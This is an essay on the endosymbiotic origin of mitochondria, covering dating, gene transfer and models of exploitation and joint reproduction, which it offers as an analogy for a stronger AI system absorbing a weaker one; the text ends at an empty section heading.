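# Endosymbiosis and organelle gene transfer as a model for the merger of unequal AI systems

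## The merger that made the mitochondrion, and the question it raises for AI systems

Mitochondria are small compartments inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi, where they release energy from food. They descend from a free-living bacterium that began living inside another cell roughly two billion years ago. Biologists call an organism that lives inside the cells of another an endosymbiont, and the other organism its host. Most endosymbionts remain separate organisms, but the mitochondrion became an organelle, a working part of the cell that cannot function without proteins encoded in the host's genes.

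This history offers a model for a merger in which a stronger AI system takes in a weaker one. How well the model fits depends on what ties a mitochondrion to its cell.

### Cells, genomes and mitochondria

A cell is a tiny, membrane-bound volume of watery fluid that can grow and divide. It carries its hereditary instructions in DNA, a long chainlike molecule. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for making one protein, and proteins do most of the cell's chemical work. The cell copies its genes into a related molecule, RNA, and structures called ribosomes read these copies to build proteins. A cell's genome is all of its DNA.

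Bacteria and archaea, together called prokaryotes, are mostly single-celled organisms whose cells have no nucleus. Archaeal genomes are small and circular, like those of bacteria, but archaea copy, read and repair their DNA with machinery strikingly similar to ours, as the review *Asgard archaea* explains. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms (protists) are eukaryotes. Their cells keep most of their DNA in a nucleus, a compartment with its own membrane, and also have an elaborate internal skeleton and a system of inner membranes.

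Nearly all eukaryotes have mitochondria, though a few have lost them. The main job of a mitochondrion, according to the review *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (2024), is oxidative phosphorylation. Electrons from food pass along a chain of protein complexes in the mitochondrion's inner membrane and end up on oxygen. The energy they release pumps protons across the membrane. The protons flow back through an enzyme, ATP synthase, which uses the flow to make ATP, the molecule that powers much of what a cell does. Some mitochondria work without oxygen. Those that use oxygen for respiration all keep some DNA of their own, known as mtDNA, and ribosomes to make the proteins it encodes.

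### Who merged, and when

The bacterial ancestry of mitochondria is the best-established part of this history. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, call the origin of mitochondria from an alphaproteobacterium "indisputable". Alphaproteobacteria are a large group that includes free-living species and parasites that live in other cells. The ancestor's exact position in the bacterial family tree is less certain. *On the origin of mitochondria* describes a long dispute between studies that place it next to the Rickettsiales, an order rich in such parasites, and others that place it near free-living species. Since 2018 some researchers have placed it just outside the Alphaproteobacteria, so careful authors write "alphaproteobacterium-like".

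The host was probably an archaeon. Its closest known relatives are the Asgard archaea, which biologists discovered about ten years ago. Tobiasson and colleagues grouped eukaryotic proteins into 13,500 clusters and looked for the nearest prokaryotic relatives of each. In the 4,290 clusters that gave a clear enough signal, Asgard archaea accounted for half of the total statistical weight, spread across most of the cell's systems. The alphaproteobacterial share was much smaller and lay mainly in energy conversion.

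Eukaryotic membranes are evidence against a simple archaeal host. Archaea and bacteria build their membranes from different lipids, and eukaryotes have the bacterial kind. Either the host's descendants switched to bacterial lipids, or a bacterium had engulfed the archaeon before the mitochondrial ancestor arrived. Tobiasson and colleagues consider the first explanation simpler but say the host's nature is unresolved.

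There may also have been more than two contributors. Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, reconstructed the proteins of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes. Under strict thresholds, they traced 4.0% of them to Alphaproteobacteria and 3.3% to Asgard archaea, but also 3.9% to Myxococcota and 2.2% to Planctomycetota, two other groups of bacteria. Their Asgard figure is far below the 50% that Tobiasson and colleagues report, but much of the gap probably comes from how the proteins were counted. Bernabeu and colleagues calculated their percentages from the whole set of proteins, a third of which had no prokaryotic relative that passed their filters. Both teams find that the mitochondrial ancestor supplied only a modest share of eukaryotic genes.

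Dating the merger is harder, because it left no branching point of its own in the tree of life. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) dated it indirectly with a molecular clock, which estimates time from the differences that build up between gene sequences and is calibrated with fossils. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the two copies then become different over time, so the clock can date the duplication. Duplicates are much more common in eukaryotes than in prokaryotes. Kay and colleagues therefore reason that when genes from the mitochondrial ancestor began to be duplicated, they were probably already part of a lineage that was becoming eukaryotic.

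On this evidence, the ancestor's line split from its known bacterial relatives between 2.37 and 2.13 billion years ago, and the partnership had begun by about 2.2 billion years ago. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, which certainly had mitochondria, lived between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago.

Kay and colleagues also conclude from the same clock that the host already had a nucleus, a complex skeleton and inner membranes before the bacterium entered it. This contradicts the influential older view, held by Martin, Garg and Zimorski in *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin* (2015), that only cells with mitochondria had enough energy to evolve such complexity. The merger was more unequal if it happened late, because the bacterium then joined a cell already far more complex than itself, than if it happened early and two fairly simple cells became complex together.

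The late date currently has better support. Sebé Pedrós, a biologist at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona, points out that the studies by Kay, Tobiasson and Bernabeu and their colleagues largely agree on it. But Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the host's genes may have changed unusually fast, in which case a molecular clock could overestimate how much time had passed. An endosymbiont that handled oxygen would have produced reactive by-products that damage DNA, inside a host with no history of coping with them. Bernabeu and colleagues also infer the order of events from amounts of sequence change, so the objection, if it is right, might weaken their result too, though it would not cast doubt on the merger itself.

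Biologists took most of a century to accept that a merger had produced the mitochondrion. Constantin Mereschkowsky made the first thorough case for endosymbiosis in 1905, as Martin and colleagues recount, though his case was for plastids, the compartments in which plants carry out photosynthesis. According to Sato, in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries*, the idea had no effect on biology for the next half-century. Lynn Margulis, then Lynn Sagan, revived it in 1967 for both plastids and mitochondria, in a paper that several journals had rejected, according to *Symbiosis is woman*. She also proposed that the cell's whiplike flagellum came from a spiral bacterium, and *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis* notes that not all of her proposals won acceptance.

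Molecular evidence changed biologists' minds. In *The Philosophical Approach*, an interview with Gitschier, Ford Doolittle recalls that Linda Bonen came to Halifax from Carl Woese's laboratory with a way of fingerprinting RNA. The method labels RNA with radioactive phosphorus, cuts it up with enzymes and sorts the fragments. Comparisons of ribosomal RNA and a few genes linked plastids to cyanobacteria, and later work linked mitochondria to Alphaproteobacteria. According to *The past, present and future of mitochondrial genomics*, the theory was orthodoxy by the end of the 1980s.

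### What became of the bacterium's genome

The bacterium that entered the host had thousands of protein-coding genes. Mitochondria today have between 1 and about 70, depending on the species. Over 99% of the ancestor's genes have disappeared or moved into the host's nucleus. Biologists call the movement of genes into the nucleus endosymbiotic gene transfer.

The mitochondrial genome lost most of its genes early. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* estimates that the last common eukaryotic ancestor had at least 69 protein-coding genes in its mitochondrial genome, and one group of protists, the jakobids, still has nearly that many. In most other lineages the number fell further, apparently in bursts separated by long stable periods, and it has changed rather little in the last billion years. No known eukaryote that respires with oxygen has lost its mitochondrial DNA completely.

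### How two organisms become one

Biologists class the origin of the eukaryotic cell as a major evolutionary transition in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a new individual. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) require that the parts can no longer replicate outside the larger unit, and that they have so little conflict that the whole behaves, in evolutionary terms, like a single organism.

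Many close partnerships fail this test. Legumes, for example, get nitrogen from bacteria called rhizobia that live in their roots. But the plants can grow and reproduce without rhizobia, and some rhizobia take the plant's resources and give little back. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphid cells, passes because the aphids cannot survive without it and it does best by helping them reproduce.

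In 2000, David Queller divided the major transitions into two types. In a fraternal transition the parts are relatives, like the cells of an animal's body, which all descend from one fertilised egg. In an egalitarian transition the parts are unrelated, as in the standard example, the eukaryotic cell. *Evolutionary Connectionism* adds that fraternal transitions are driven mainly by economies of scale, and egalitarian ones by the gains from partners doing different things.

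The distinction matters because natural selection can favour sacrifice for relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, it does so when rB − C > 0, where B is the benefit to the recipient, C the cost to the helper and r their genetic relatedness. A body cell that gives up reproducing can still pass on its genes through the related cells it helps. Between a bacterium and an archaeon, r is effectively zero, which leaves −C, so selection favours helping only if it also benefits the helper.

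"Egalitarian" is a misleading word for this. It means only that the partners are not kin and that each brings its own hereditary line into the union. They can still be unequal in power, as they plainly are in the eukaryotic cell.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes such transitions as the point at which the parts come to share a reproductive fate. Anything that makes a part's survival and reproduction depend on those of the whole can be called a fate-binding mechanism. There are several candidates in the mitochondrion's case. One is dependence, which grows when a partner that has evolved alongside another does worse alone than it did before. Another is joint reproduction, in which host and endosymbiont multiply as one unit. Gene loss and gene transfer leave the endosymbiont without some of the genes it needs, and protein import, the transport of proteins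 from the host into the organelle, makes up for the missing genes. Uniparental inheritance, usually through the mother, limits the mixing of rival mitochondrial lines. The host also controls how much its organelles replicate.

These mechanisms may have appeared at different times, and some may create stronger dependence than others. Some also make only one partner dependent on the other. A host that loses a useful endosymbiont might recover or find another, while an endosymbiont that has lost essential genes cannot survive outside its host.

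### Unequal in what?

Partners can be unequal in size, in control and in what they gain, and the three need not go together.

Size is the easiest to measure. Bernabeu and colleagues estimate that the last common eukaryotic ancestor had between 7,750 and 12,900 protein families, depending on how strictly they count, and that only about 70 of its genes were in the mitochondria. However, this imbalance is a result of the merger, so it is little evidence of how the two cells compared when they first met.

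One partner controls the other to the extent that its genes determine what the other can do, including when it grows and divides. Nuclear genes now encode most of a mitochondrion's proteins, so the host has most of the control. The mitochondrion's small size did not by itself guarantee this, since a tiny parasite can take over a much larger cell.

Gain is the hardest to judge. Zachar and Boza (2020), in *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, warn against inferring from the present arrangement that the partnership began as a mutually beneficial one. The host may first have swallowed the bacterium as food, or the bacterium may have entered as a parasite. They add that even now, one could say eukaryotes simply exploit their mitochondria for ATP. They favour an exploitative beginning, partly because nobody has shown an endosymbiosis developing from two species feeding each other. This is weak support,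 since they acknowledge that there is no direct evidence for predation or parasitism at the origin of mitochondria either. Their warning still holds, because the fact that two lineages have stayed together for two billion years does not prove that both are better off for it.

### The question for AI systems

Rainey applies the theory of transitions to AI, but he considers unions between AI and humans. A merger between two AI systems is a separate case and could take more than one form. Two systems of similar strength might bargain, and perhaps combine their goals in a single utility function, a joint ranking of the outcomes they prefer. In absorption, the unequal case, the stronger system keeps its identity and control, and the weaker becomes a component. The weaker system might then depend on the stronger for computing power, lose abilities, or run only when the stronger one calls on it.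 But someone may have kept a complete copy of the weaker system from before the merger, which no mitochondrion has. If a stronger system absorbs a weaker one, would anything bind the two together as these mechanisms bind the mitochondrion to its cell?

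## How a partner can become dependent without benefiting

A mitochondrion cannot live outside a cell, and most eukaryotic cells cannot live without their mitochondria. This dependence does not prove that each benefits from the other. Separating two partners only shows how well they do alone now, after they have evolved together for a long time. A partner might do badly alone because the partnership has made it unfit to live independently, and it might have done better if the partnership had never formed.

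In *Symbiosis through exploitation and the merger of lineages in evolution*, Law and Dieckmann (1998) distinguish dependence from benefit by considering how well each species did alone before the two met. They measure success by abundance, the number of individuals in a stable population. A species has become dependent on its partner if its abundance without the partner has fallen since the two began to evolve together. It has benefited if it is now more abundant with the partner than it originally was alone.

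Suppose a species had a population of 100 before it met its partner. It now has 70 with the partner and would have 20 without it. Its dependence is 80 (100 − 20) and its benefit is −30 (70 − 100). Losing the partner would reduce its population by 50, the sum of its dependence and benefit. A biologist who saw only this drop from 70 to 20 would wrongly conclude that the species had benefited from the partner.

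### A model of exploiter and victim

Law and Dieckmann asked whether two species could merge into a single reproducing unit while one continued to exploit the other. Most earlier explanations assumed that each partner gave the other something useful. Such cooperation is hard to start, because the help may have to exceed some threshold before it brings any benefit. An earlier model by Yamamura began with a parasite, but it assumed there was already substantial vertical transmission, the passing of an endosymbiont from a host to its offspring. Law and Dieckmann begin with almost none.

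Their model has two species, each with its own food resource. An individual of one species can meet an individual of the other and form a joint unit, in which resources can pass between them. The exploiter lets nothing through to its partner, while the victim loses resources to the exploiter. If one of them dies, the other goes back to living alone. With E free-living exploiters, V free-living victims and J joint units, the numbers change like this:

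dE/dt = (b₁ − d₁)E − eEV + (f₁ + m₂)J

dV/dt = (b₂ − d₂)V − eEV + (f₂ + m₁)J

dJ/dt = eEV + (j − m₁ − m₂)J

Subscript 1 marks the exploiter and subscript 2 the victim. Free-living individuals have birth rate b and death rate d, and e is the rate at which they meet and pair up. Inside a joint unit, m is a member's death rate, f is the rate at which a member produces free-living offspring, and j is the rate at which the unit produces another joint unit.

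Once the populations have stopped changing, all three lines equal zero. Adding the first and the third then gives:

(b₁ − d₁)E + (f₁ + j − m₁)J = 0

The same holds for the victim. Since E and J are both positive, the two brackets must have opposite signs unless both are zero. So if a species has more births than deaths in the joint units, it has more deaths than births outside them.

Each species has two traits that can evolve, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first sets how much an individual loses to its partner, and an individual that loses less has more offspring. The second affects the share of births that are joint, in which an offspring of each species starts life in a new joint unit. The rate of joint births depends on the two species' values multiplied together, so there are none if either value is zero.

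A mutation in the second trait moves some of an individual's offspring from the free-living state to the joint one without changing their total number. It spreads when d is greater than b, because free-living members of the species then die faster than they reproduce. The two species can merge only if this is true of both.

### Why the cost of defence matters

The exploiter meets this condition from the start. It does well in joint units by taking resources from the victim, so selection favours exploiters with more joint births. The victim does worse in joint units, so selection favours victims whose offspring live free, and joint births stay rare. Victims that lose less to their exploiters also leave more offspring. If defence does not otherwise reduce their fitness, victims evolve to lose less and less until no resources pass to the exploiter. Both species then do equally well together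 or apart, so selection no longer acts on joint births and the species do not merge.

Law and Dieckmann then made defence costly. In this version, any change in the victim's first trait from its starting value s₀ raises its death rate when it lives alone:

d = D × exp[ω(s − s₀)²]

D is the original death rate, and ω sets how steeply the death rate rises as the trait changes. With ω = 10, the value in their simulation, a change of 0.1 in the trait raises the death rate by about a tenth, and a change of 0.4 raises it almost fivefold, so the first defences add much less to the death rate than later ones.

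Victims still evolve defences, because they meet exploiters often enough for the benefit in joint units to outweigh the extra deaths outside. But as the defences strengthen, free-living victims die faster, and soon their deaths exceed their births. The rising death rate also stops the defences from becoming complete. Selection now favours joint births in both species, and the second trait rises to its maximum in both. By the end, all the offspring victims have in joint units start life in new joint units. Most of the exploiter's do too, but a small flow of resources from the victim still gives it some surplus offspring, which have to live free.

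Law and Dieckmann compared the abundance of each species before and after this evolution, with its partner and without it:

| | Alone, before | With partner, before | Alone, after | With partner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 4500 | 7001 | 4500 | 5482 |
| Victim | 4500 | 1154 | 212 | 2531 |

The victim has become heavily dependent on the exploiter. The population it can sustain alone has fallen from 4500 to 212, so it can barely survive without the exploiter. It has not benefited, because its population with the exploiter is 2531, down from the 4500 it began with alone. The exploiter has benefited, rising from 4500 to 5482, and has not become dependent, since its population would return to 4500 without the victims. Its free-living members have more deaths than births while victims are present because exploiters in joint units compete with them for the same resource.

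The victim looks better off if we compare its final state with its state when the exploiter first arrived. Its abundance was only 1154 then, and it has more than doubled since. Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, use similar reasoning. They call the final state of such a partnership mutualistic because the victim now reproduces faster inside it than it could alone with the exploiter around. They also say that the victim would do best if it never met the exploiter. They agree with Law and Dieckmann about what happens in the model, and differ only in what they compare the victim's final state with.

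The result depends on the victim's defences being a burden even when it lives alone. Law and Dieckmann note that a victim able to switch on its defences only inside the partnership would avoid this burden entirely, and they think many organisms could have such control. They also note that the model puts only one individual of each species in each joint unit, although a host cell can hold many endosymbionts. The model also leaves out the possibility that both partners die together, which is a danger for a bacterium living inside another cell.

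### Jeon's amoebae

The disadvantage in the model is based on an experiment by K. W. Jeon, who published the first results in 1972. Rod-shaped bacteria had infected some of his amoebae by chance. (Law and Dieckmann give the species as *Amoeba proteus*, Sørensen and colleagues as *Amoeba discoides*.) At first, infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and coped less well with starvation, and some died. Jeon kept host and bacteria together for five years without selecting for cooperation. By then the amoebae were growing normally, although they contained as many bacteria as before.

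Jeon swapped nuclei between the evolved amoebae and ancestral ones to test whether the bacteria had simply become milder. Sørensen and colleagues report that the evolved nucleus could no longer survive without the bacteria, so the host itself had changed.

According to Law and Dieckmann, 93% of amoeba clones were viable before the bacterial infection. After the amoebae and bacteria had evolved together, 82% were viable with the bacteria and 7% without them. The amoebae had come to need the bacteria, yet they did no better with them than their ancestors had done alone. The dependent partner here was the host, the larger of the two, so living inside another cell does not by itself decide which partner becomes dependent.

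The result matches the model only roughly, because Jeon measured viability and the model predicts abundance. The experiment also had no comparison groups that could show what caused the change. The figures fit a burden of defence, but they also fit what Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls an addictive relationship. In such a relationship, the endosymbiont takes over part of a core process in the host, or becomes part of that process, so the host can no longer do without it, even if the host gained nothing from the new arrangement.

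### Other ways for life alone to get worse

The same mutation can help an organism inside a host and harm it outside. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, argue that such trade-offs are important early in a symbiosis because they reduce the ability to live alone much faster than the decay of unused genes does. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave stinkbugs laboratory *E. coli* in place of a bacterium the insects need. The insects did poorly at first. Over two years of passing from insect to insect, the *E. coli* became a useful partner. The researchers found that this took only a single mutation in either of two regulatory genes, which affect the activity of hundreds of others. The evolved bacteria also grew less well on their own.

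The *E. coli* lived in a special organ of the insect, not inside its cells, so this was not quite endosymbiosis. But the case suggests that the escape route in Law and Dieckmann's model may often be unavailable. An organism cannot switch off a mutation as it can a defence, so the bacterium still suffers the mutation's harmful effects when it leaves.

Adapting to life outside a host does not always make a microbe worse at living inside one. *Vibrio fischeri* is a glowing bacterium that lives in squid and in open water. When researchers let it evolve outside its host at different levels of acidity, some populations became better at living free but worse at living in squid, while others became better at both.

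An endosymbiont can also lose its outside option (what it could obtain by leaving) because its rivals outside have improved. Sørensen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nakajima and colleagues kept an alga, a bacterium and the single-celled predator *Tetrahymena* together in culture for over five years without adding any resources. Some of the algae began living inside *Tetrahymena*, while others stayed outside and formed clumps. The algae that had adapted to life outside outcompeted those that escaped from *Tetrahymena*.

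### Do endosymbionts benefit?

Biologists have often assumed that nutritional symbioses, in which partners supply each other with food, benefit both sides, and have thought the same of organelles. Keeling and McCutcheon (2017), in *Endosymbiosis*, question whether these relationships are mutualisms and ask whether they might be power struggles instead. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) cites them for the point that the drawbacks and benefits can look different depending on the point of reference, even for mitochondria.

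Testing whether a dependent partner benefits requires partners that can still live apart. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled freshwater organism, usually contains hundreds of green algae called *Chlorella*. The algae supply sugar and oxygen from photosynthesis, and the host supplies nitrogen, which looks like a fair exchange. In *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (2016), Lowe, Minter and colleagues grew each species with and without the other at several light levels.

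The algae's effect on the host depended on the light. In the dark, hosts with algae died faster than they reproduced, while hosts without algae grew. At intermediate light, the algae made no useful difference. In the brightest light, hosts with algae grew about twice as fast as hosts without them when food was plentiful, and five times as fast when it was scarce.

The algae did not benefit at any light level. Free algae became steadily more abundant as the light increased, while the number inside hosts peaked in dim light and was lowest in the brightest light. Strong light did not harm the free algae, so the hosts were most likely limiting the number inside them. Each alga makes more sugar in bright light, so a host needs fewer of them and can give them less nitrogen. The algae inside hosts also photosynthesised less efficiently than free ones, which suggests that they were short of nitrogen.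 Lowe and colleagues found escaped algae living alongside the hosts only in dimmer light, where the hosts were getting nothing from them, and not in bright light, where the algae had most to gain by leaving.

This experiment compared today's algae inside and outside hosts. Law and Dieckmann's test of benefit would instead compare today's algae inside hosts with free algae from before the partnership began. If life inside *Paramecium* has made the algae worse at living alone, their ancestors would have done better outside than today's algae do, and the true loss is larger than the one Lowe and colleagues measured.

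A more serious problem is that the free algae in the laboratory faced no predators or viruses. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that in a pond, protection from these dangers might make living inside a host worthwhile. The same caution applies to corals. According to Sørensen and colleagues, the algae in corals hand over about 95% of the products of their photosynthesis and take 70 to 100 days to double in number, compared with 3 days when they live free. To judge whether the algae benefit, we would also need to know how many free algae survive in the sea.

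The benefit can also depend on the environment. In *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis*, Kamal, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe how a young partnership between *Tetrahymena* and an alga shifts between mutualism and parasitism as the environment changes.

*Paramecium* and the *Chlorella* algae inside it are a useful check on Law and Dieckmann's model, because exploitation has often failed to make the algae dependent on their host. The algae that Lowe and colleagues studied can still live alone. In some strains from other places, only the host depends on its partner, and in a few, both do. Lowe and colleagues suggest that a conflict of interests may favour algae that keep the ability to live alone, which would slow or prevent a merger. In the model, exploitation leads to a merger only when the victim's defences harm its ability to live outside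 the host, and many of these algae have evidently kept that ability.

In *Mutualism on the edge*, Jenkins (2024) argues that an endosymbiosis between selfish organisms stays stable only if cellular processes restrain both partners. For *Paramecium* and its algae, Sørensen and colleagues list only controls that the host exerts. For example, it digests algae that stop photosynthesising and regulates when the others divide.

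*Euplotes*, another single-celled organism, cannot survive without endosymbiotic bacteria such as *Polynucleobacter*. *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017), a UBC Science news release about research by Vittorio Boscaro, Patrick Keeling and colleagues, reports that *Euplotes* keeps taking in fresh bacteria from the water and discarding the old ones. Boscaro says the bacteria gain no advantage, and Keeling compares their position to death row, where a prisoner is safe and well fed for a while.

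Boscaro's team studied genomes, whereas Lowe and colleagues measured growth with and without a host. The finding from Boscaro's team is therefore mainly about what happens to a line of bacteria over many generations. An individual bacterium might live quite well inside *Euplotes*, even though its descendants are likely to be eliminated. The host needs some *Polynucleobacter*, but not any particular line of it, so this need doesn't protect any one line from elimination.

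### Exploitation or mutual benefit at the origin of mitochondria

None of these organisms is a mitochondrion, and many hypotheses about the origin of mitochondria begin with cooperation. Zachar and Boza list several, including the hydrogen hypothesis and the reverse flow model. These hypotheses are based on syntrophy, in which two microbes together break down a substance that neither could break down alone. Unrelated cells would therefore benefit from staying close together long before one lived inside the other.

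A microbe that cheats, taking from its partner and giving nothing back, should outgrow relatives that cooperate. A mathematical model in *Eco-evolutionary modelling of microbial syntrophy indicates the robustness of cross-feeding over cross-facilitation* shows that whether cheats win depends on what the partners exchange. Cheats eventually undermine a partnership in which each microbe secretes enzymes that help the other to feed. Cooperators win when each feeds on waste that would otherwise slow the other's growth, because a microbe has to get rid of its waste anyway and does better when something nearby consumes it. The model therefore supports cross-feeding as a possible first step towards the mitochondrion, and counts against the exchange of enzymes.

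Even so, cross-feeding may not hold two microbes together permanently. Zachar and Boza had already noted in their 2020 review that partners in syntrophy can become independent again if one of them finds another source of what it needs. They also argued that no known endosymbiosis began with syntrophy, but this claim is narrower than it sounds. A reviewer of *Breath-giving cooperation*, an earlier survey of these hypotheses, objected that methane-producing microbes live as endosymbionts inside ciliates, the group that includes *Paramecium*. *Breath-giving cooperation* then limited its claim to obligate endosymbiosis among prokaryotes, in which the partners can no longer live apart. Endosymbiosis of any kind is so rare among prokaryotes that the absence of syntrophic cases is weak evidence. If the host was already a complex cell when the bacterium arrived, as Kay and colleagues infer, ciliates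 may be a better comparison than prokaryotes.

Sørensen and colleagues cite a study that used family trees to infer how 42 kinds of beneficial bacterial symbionts began. It traced 32 to parasites and 9 to partners that were beneficial from the start, with one unclear. In those 32, the smaller partner began as the exploiter, whereas in *Paramecium* the host exploits the smaller partner. The ancestor of the mitochondrion could have been in either position. Brockhurst and colleagues add that exploitation is the easier way to begin, because only one partner has to gain, provided it can control the other. An exploitative beginning therefore seems somewhat more likely, but 9 cases out of 42 are too many to rule out a cooperative one.

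Even if biologists knew how the partnership began, they could not say simply whether the mitochondrion benefited. Law and Dieckmann's test requires the abundance of the mitochondrion's free-living ancestor, which nobody can now measure. The answer also depends on what life inside the host is compared with. If the host had swallowed the bacterium as food, surviving inside was better than being digested, but the bacterium might have done better still if it had never met the host.

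Whether the bacterium that became mitochondria benefited also depends on how benefit is measured. By number of descendants it has done very well, since almost every animal, plant and fungal cell contains them. But those descendants have lost nearly all of its genes and cannot live outside a cell, so their dependence is much easier to establish than their benefit.

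## From depending on each other to reproducing together

Two species can depend heavily on each other and remain two species. A fig tree needs a wasp to pollinate it, and the wasp needs the fig's fruit to complete part of its development. But figs and wasps reproduce separately, so their young have to find each other again in every generation. *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses* (Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale, 2025) uses them as an example of high dependence without joint reproduction.

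They adapt this distinction from a framework that Estrela, Kerr and Morris published in 2016. It places each partnership on a plane, with mutual dependence along one axis and joint reproduction along the other. Two organisms have become one individual only when dependence and joint reproduction are both complete, so that neither organism can live or reproduce without the other.

Joint reproduction lets natural selection act on the pair. If the partners' offspring separate, a wasp that serves its tree well does not particularly help its own descendants, who will use other trees. *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* (Camus, Alexander-Lawrie and colleagues, 2022) points out that once a host passes its endosymbionts to its offspring, their success depends on the host's reproduction as well as its survival. Strains from different hosts also mix less, which reduces competition inside each host.

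Dependence matters because inheritance alone does not stop the partners from separating. Pea aphids can pass a bacterium called *Regiella* to their young, but each can live without the other, so an aphid line that loses its *Regiella* keeps reproducing.

### A model with two kinds of commitment

Athreya and colleagues model three populations: free-living hosts (H), free-living endosymbionts (S) and pairs containing one of each (P). Hosts and endosymbionts pair up at a rate set by a, and pairs come apart at rate u:

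dH/dt = fₕH(1 − H/Kₕ) − aHS + uP

dS/dt = fₛS(1 − S/Kₛ) − aHS + uP

dP/dt = fₚP(1 − P/Kₚ) + aHS − uP

Each f is a growth rate, and each K is a carrying capacity, the size at which crowding would stop that population from growing if nothing joined or left it.

Hosts and endosymbionts each have two traits that can evolve between 0 and 1. Obligacy, Q, measures how far an organism has given up growing alone in favour of growing as part of a pair. Adhesion, A, makes pairs stay together and reproduce as a unit. The traits determine the rates as follows:

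fₕ = rₕ(1 − Qₕ)

fₛ = rₛ(1 − Qₛ)

fₚ = rₚQₕQₛAₕAₛ

u = u₀(1 − AₕAₛ)

Here rₕ, rₛ, rₚ and u₀ are the maximum rates, which are 8, 20, 10 and 50 in most of the simulations. Suppose the host has an obligacy of 0.5 and the endosymbiont 0.8, and both have an adhesion of 0.5. Free hosts then grow at 8 × 0.5 = 4 and free endosymbionts at 20 × 0.2 = 4. Pairs grow at only 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and they separate at 50 × 0.75 = 37.5.

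The formulas assume that any increase in obligacy helps the pair but slows growth outside it, a trade-off of the kind Brockhurst and colleagues describe. Athreya and colleagues leave out mutations that help the pair without harming life outside it.

To see how the traits evolve, they let the three populations settle and then introduce a few mutants with a slightly different trait. If the mutants increase, the new trait replaces the old one, and the populations settle again before the next mutation.

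### Room for pairs

When the populations have settled, all three equations equal zero. Adding the first and third gives:

fₕH(1 − H/Kₕ) + fₚP(1 − P/Kₚ) = 0

If the number of pairs is below its carrying capacity, the second term is positive, so the first must be negative. The pairs produce a surplus, which separates into free-living hosts and endosymbionts and pushes both above their own carrying capacities. Free-living organisms then die faster than they reproduce, which is also the condition under which joint births spread in Law and Dieckmann's model.

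In such a crowd, a host loses nothing by giving up independent growth. The equations multiply births and crowding deaths by the same f, so lowering fₕ reduces a host's births but reduces its crowding deaths even more. Using the same factor for both is a strong assumption. If a mutation lowered the birth rate but left crowding deaths unchanged, the host would lose more by giving up independence.

The argument also holds only if there is room for more pairs than chance meetings already produce. Before either species has evolved, pairs do not reproduce, and their number settles at aKₕKₛ/u. With the values in the simulations (a = 0.1, Kₕ = 100, Kₛ = 200, u = 50), that is 40. Athreya and colleagues propose that dependence will increase if Kₚ is above this number. In their simulations, obligacy and adhesion both evolved when Kₚ was 50 or 500, but neither did when it was 10. Changing the pairs'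 maximum growth rate from 1 to 40 did not affect whether the traits evolved.

Even above the threshold, joint reproduction may remain incomplete. Greater adhesion helps pairs reproduce, but it also means that fewer pairs separate and add members to the free-living populations. Past a certain point, this loss to the free-living populations outweighs the gain in pair reproduction. With Kₚ at 50, adhesion stopped short of its maximum in both species, while with a very high Kₚ it came close.

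Camus and colleagues describe a similar effect in endosymbionts that can spread both by infection and by inheritance. Those in growing host populations evolved a stronger tendency towards inheritance than those in full populations, where hosts had few offspring to inherit them. Athreya and colleagues' model gives pairs more room to grow, because it assumes that the partnership opens up a new way of life with its own carrying capacity, so pairs do not compete with free-living members of either species. A merger might be harder to start where pairs and free-living organisms need the same food or space.

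### Which comes first

To follow all four traits together, Athreya and colleagues removed the limit on pairs, which made the equations easier to solve and let them derive an exact rule for which mutants spread. A mutant host spreads if its value of fₕ(u/fₚ − 1) is lower than that of the other hosts.

In the example above, this value is 4 × (37.5/1 − 1) = 146. A mutation that raises the host's obligacy from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the value to 96.8. Raising the host's adhesion by the same amount lowers it only to about 112.7. Both mutations would spread, but selection favours the first more strongly.

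The difference arises because obligacy affects an organism's own growth directly, whereas adhesion works only together with the partner's adhesion. A mutant with more adhesion gains little if its partner has little. Mutual dependence (QₕQₛ) therefore rises faster than joint reproduction (AₕAₛ). The result held with different parameter values and generation times, and with the partners' traits added together instead of multiplied. But it applies only to the early stages, because well before the traits reach their maximum, pairs reproduce so fast that their number grows without limit and the simplified model no longer works.

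Evidence from living partnerships cannot yet settle whether dependence or inheritance comes first. Athreya and colleagues list ten well-studied cases. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* fits their prediction that dependence comes first, since it cannot live without its bacteria but each generation takes them in from the sea. The partnership between pea aphids and *Regiella* bacteria is inherited to some extent but involves no dependence. Athreya and colleagues acknowledge that each case shows only the partnership's current state, not how it developed.

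Camus and colleagues suggest a different order, in which inheritance comes first and the microbes lose the ability to live freely later. When a single-celled host divides, any microbes multiplying inside it end up in the daughter cells, so inheritance begins almost automatically. The two accounts are partly compatible, because joint reproduction in the model requires both inheritance and coordination between the partners' reproduction, as when mitochondria coordinate theirs with the division of the cell. A single-celled host could therefore have passed on its endosymbionts haphazardly at first, then become dependent on them, and only then evolved a reliable way of reproducing with them.

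### Why the two partners evolve unequally

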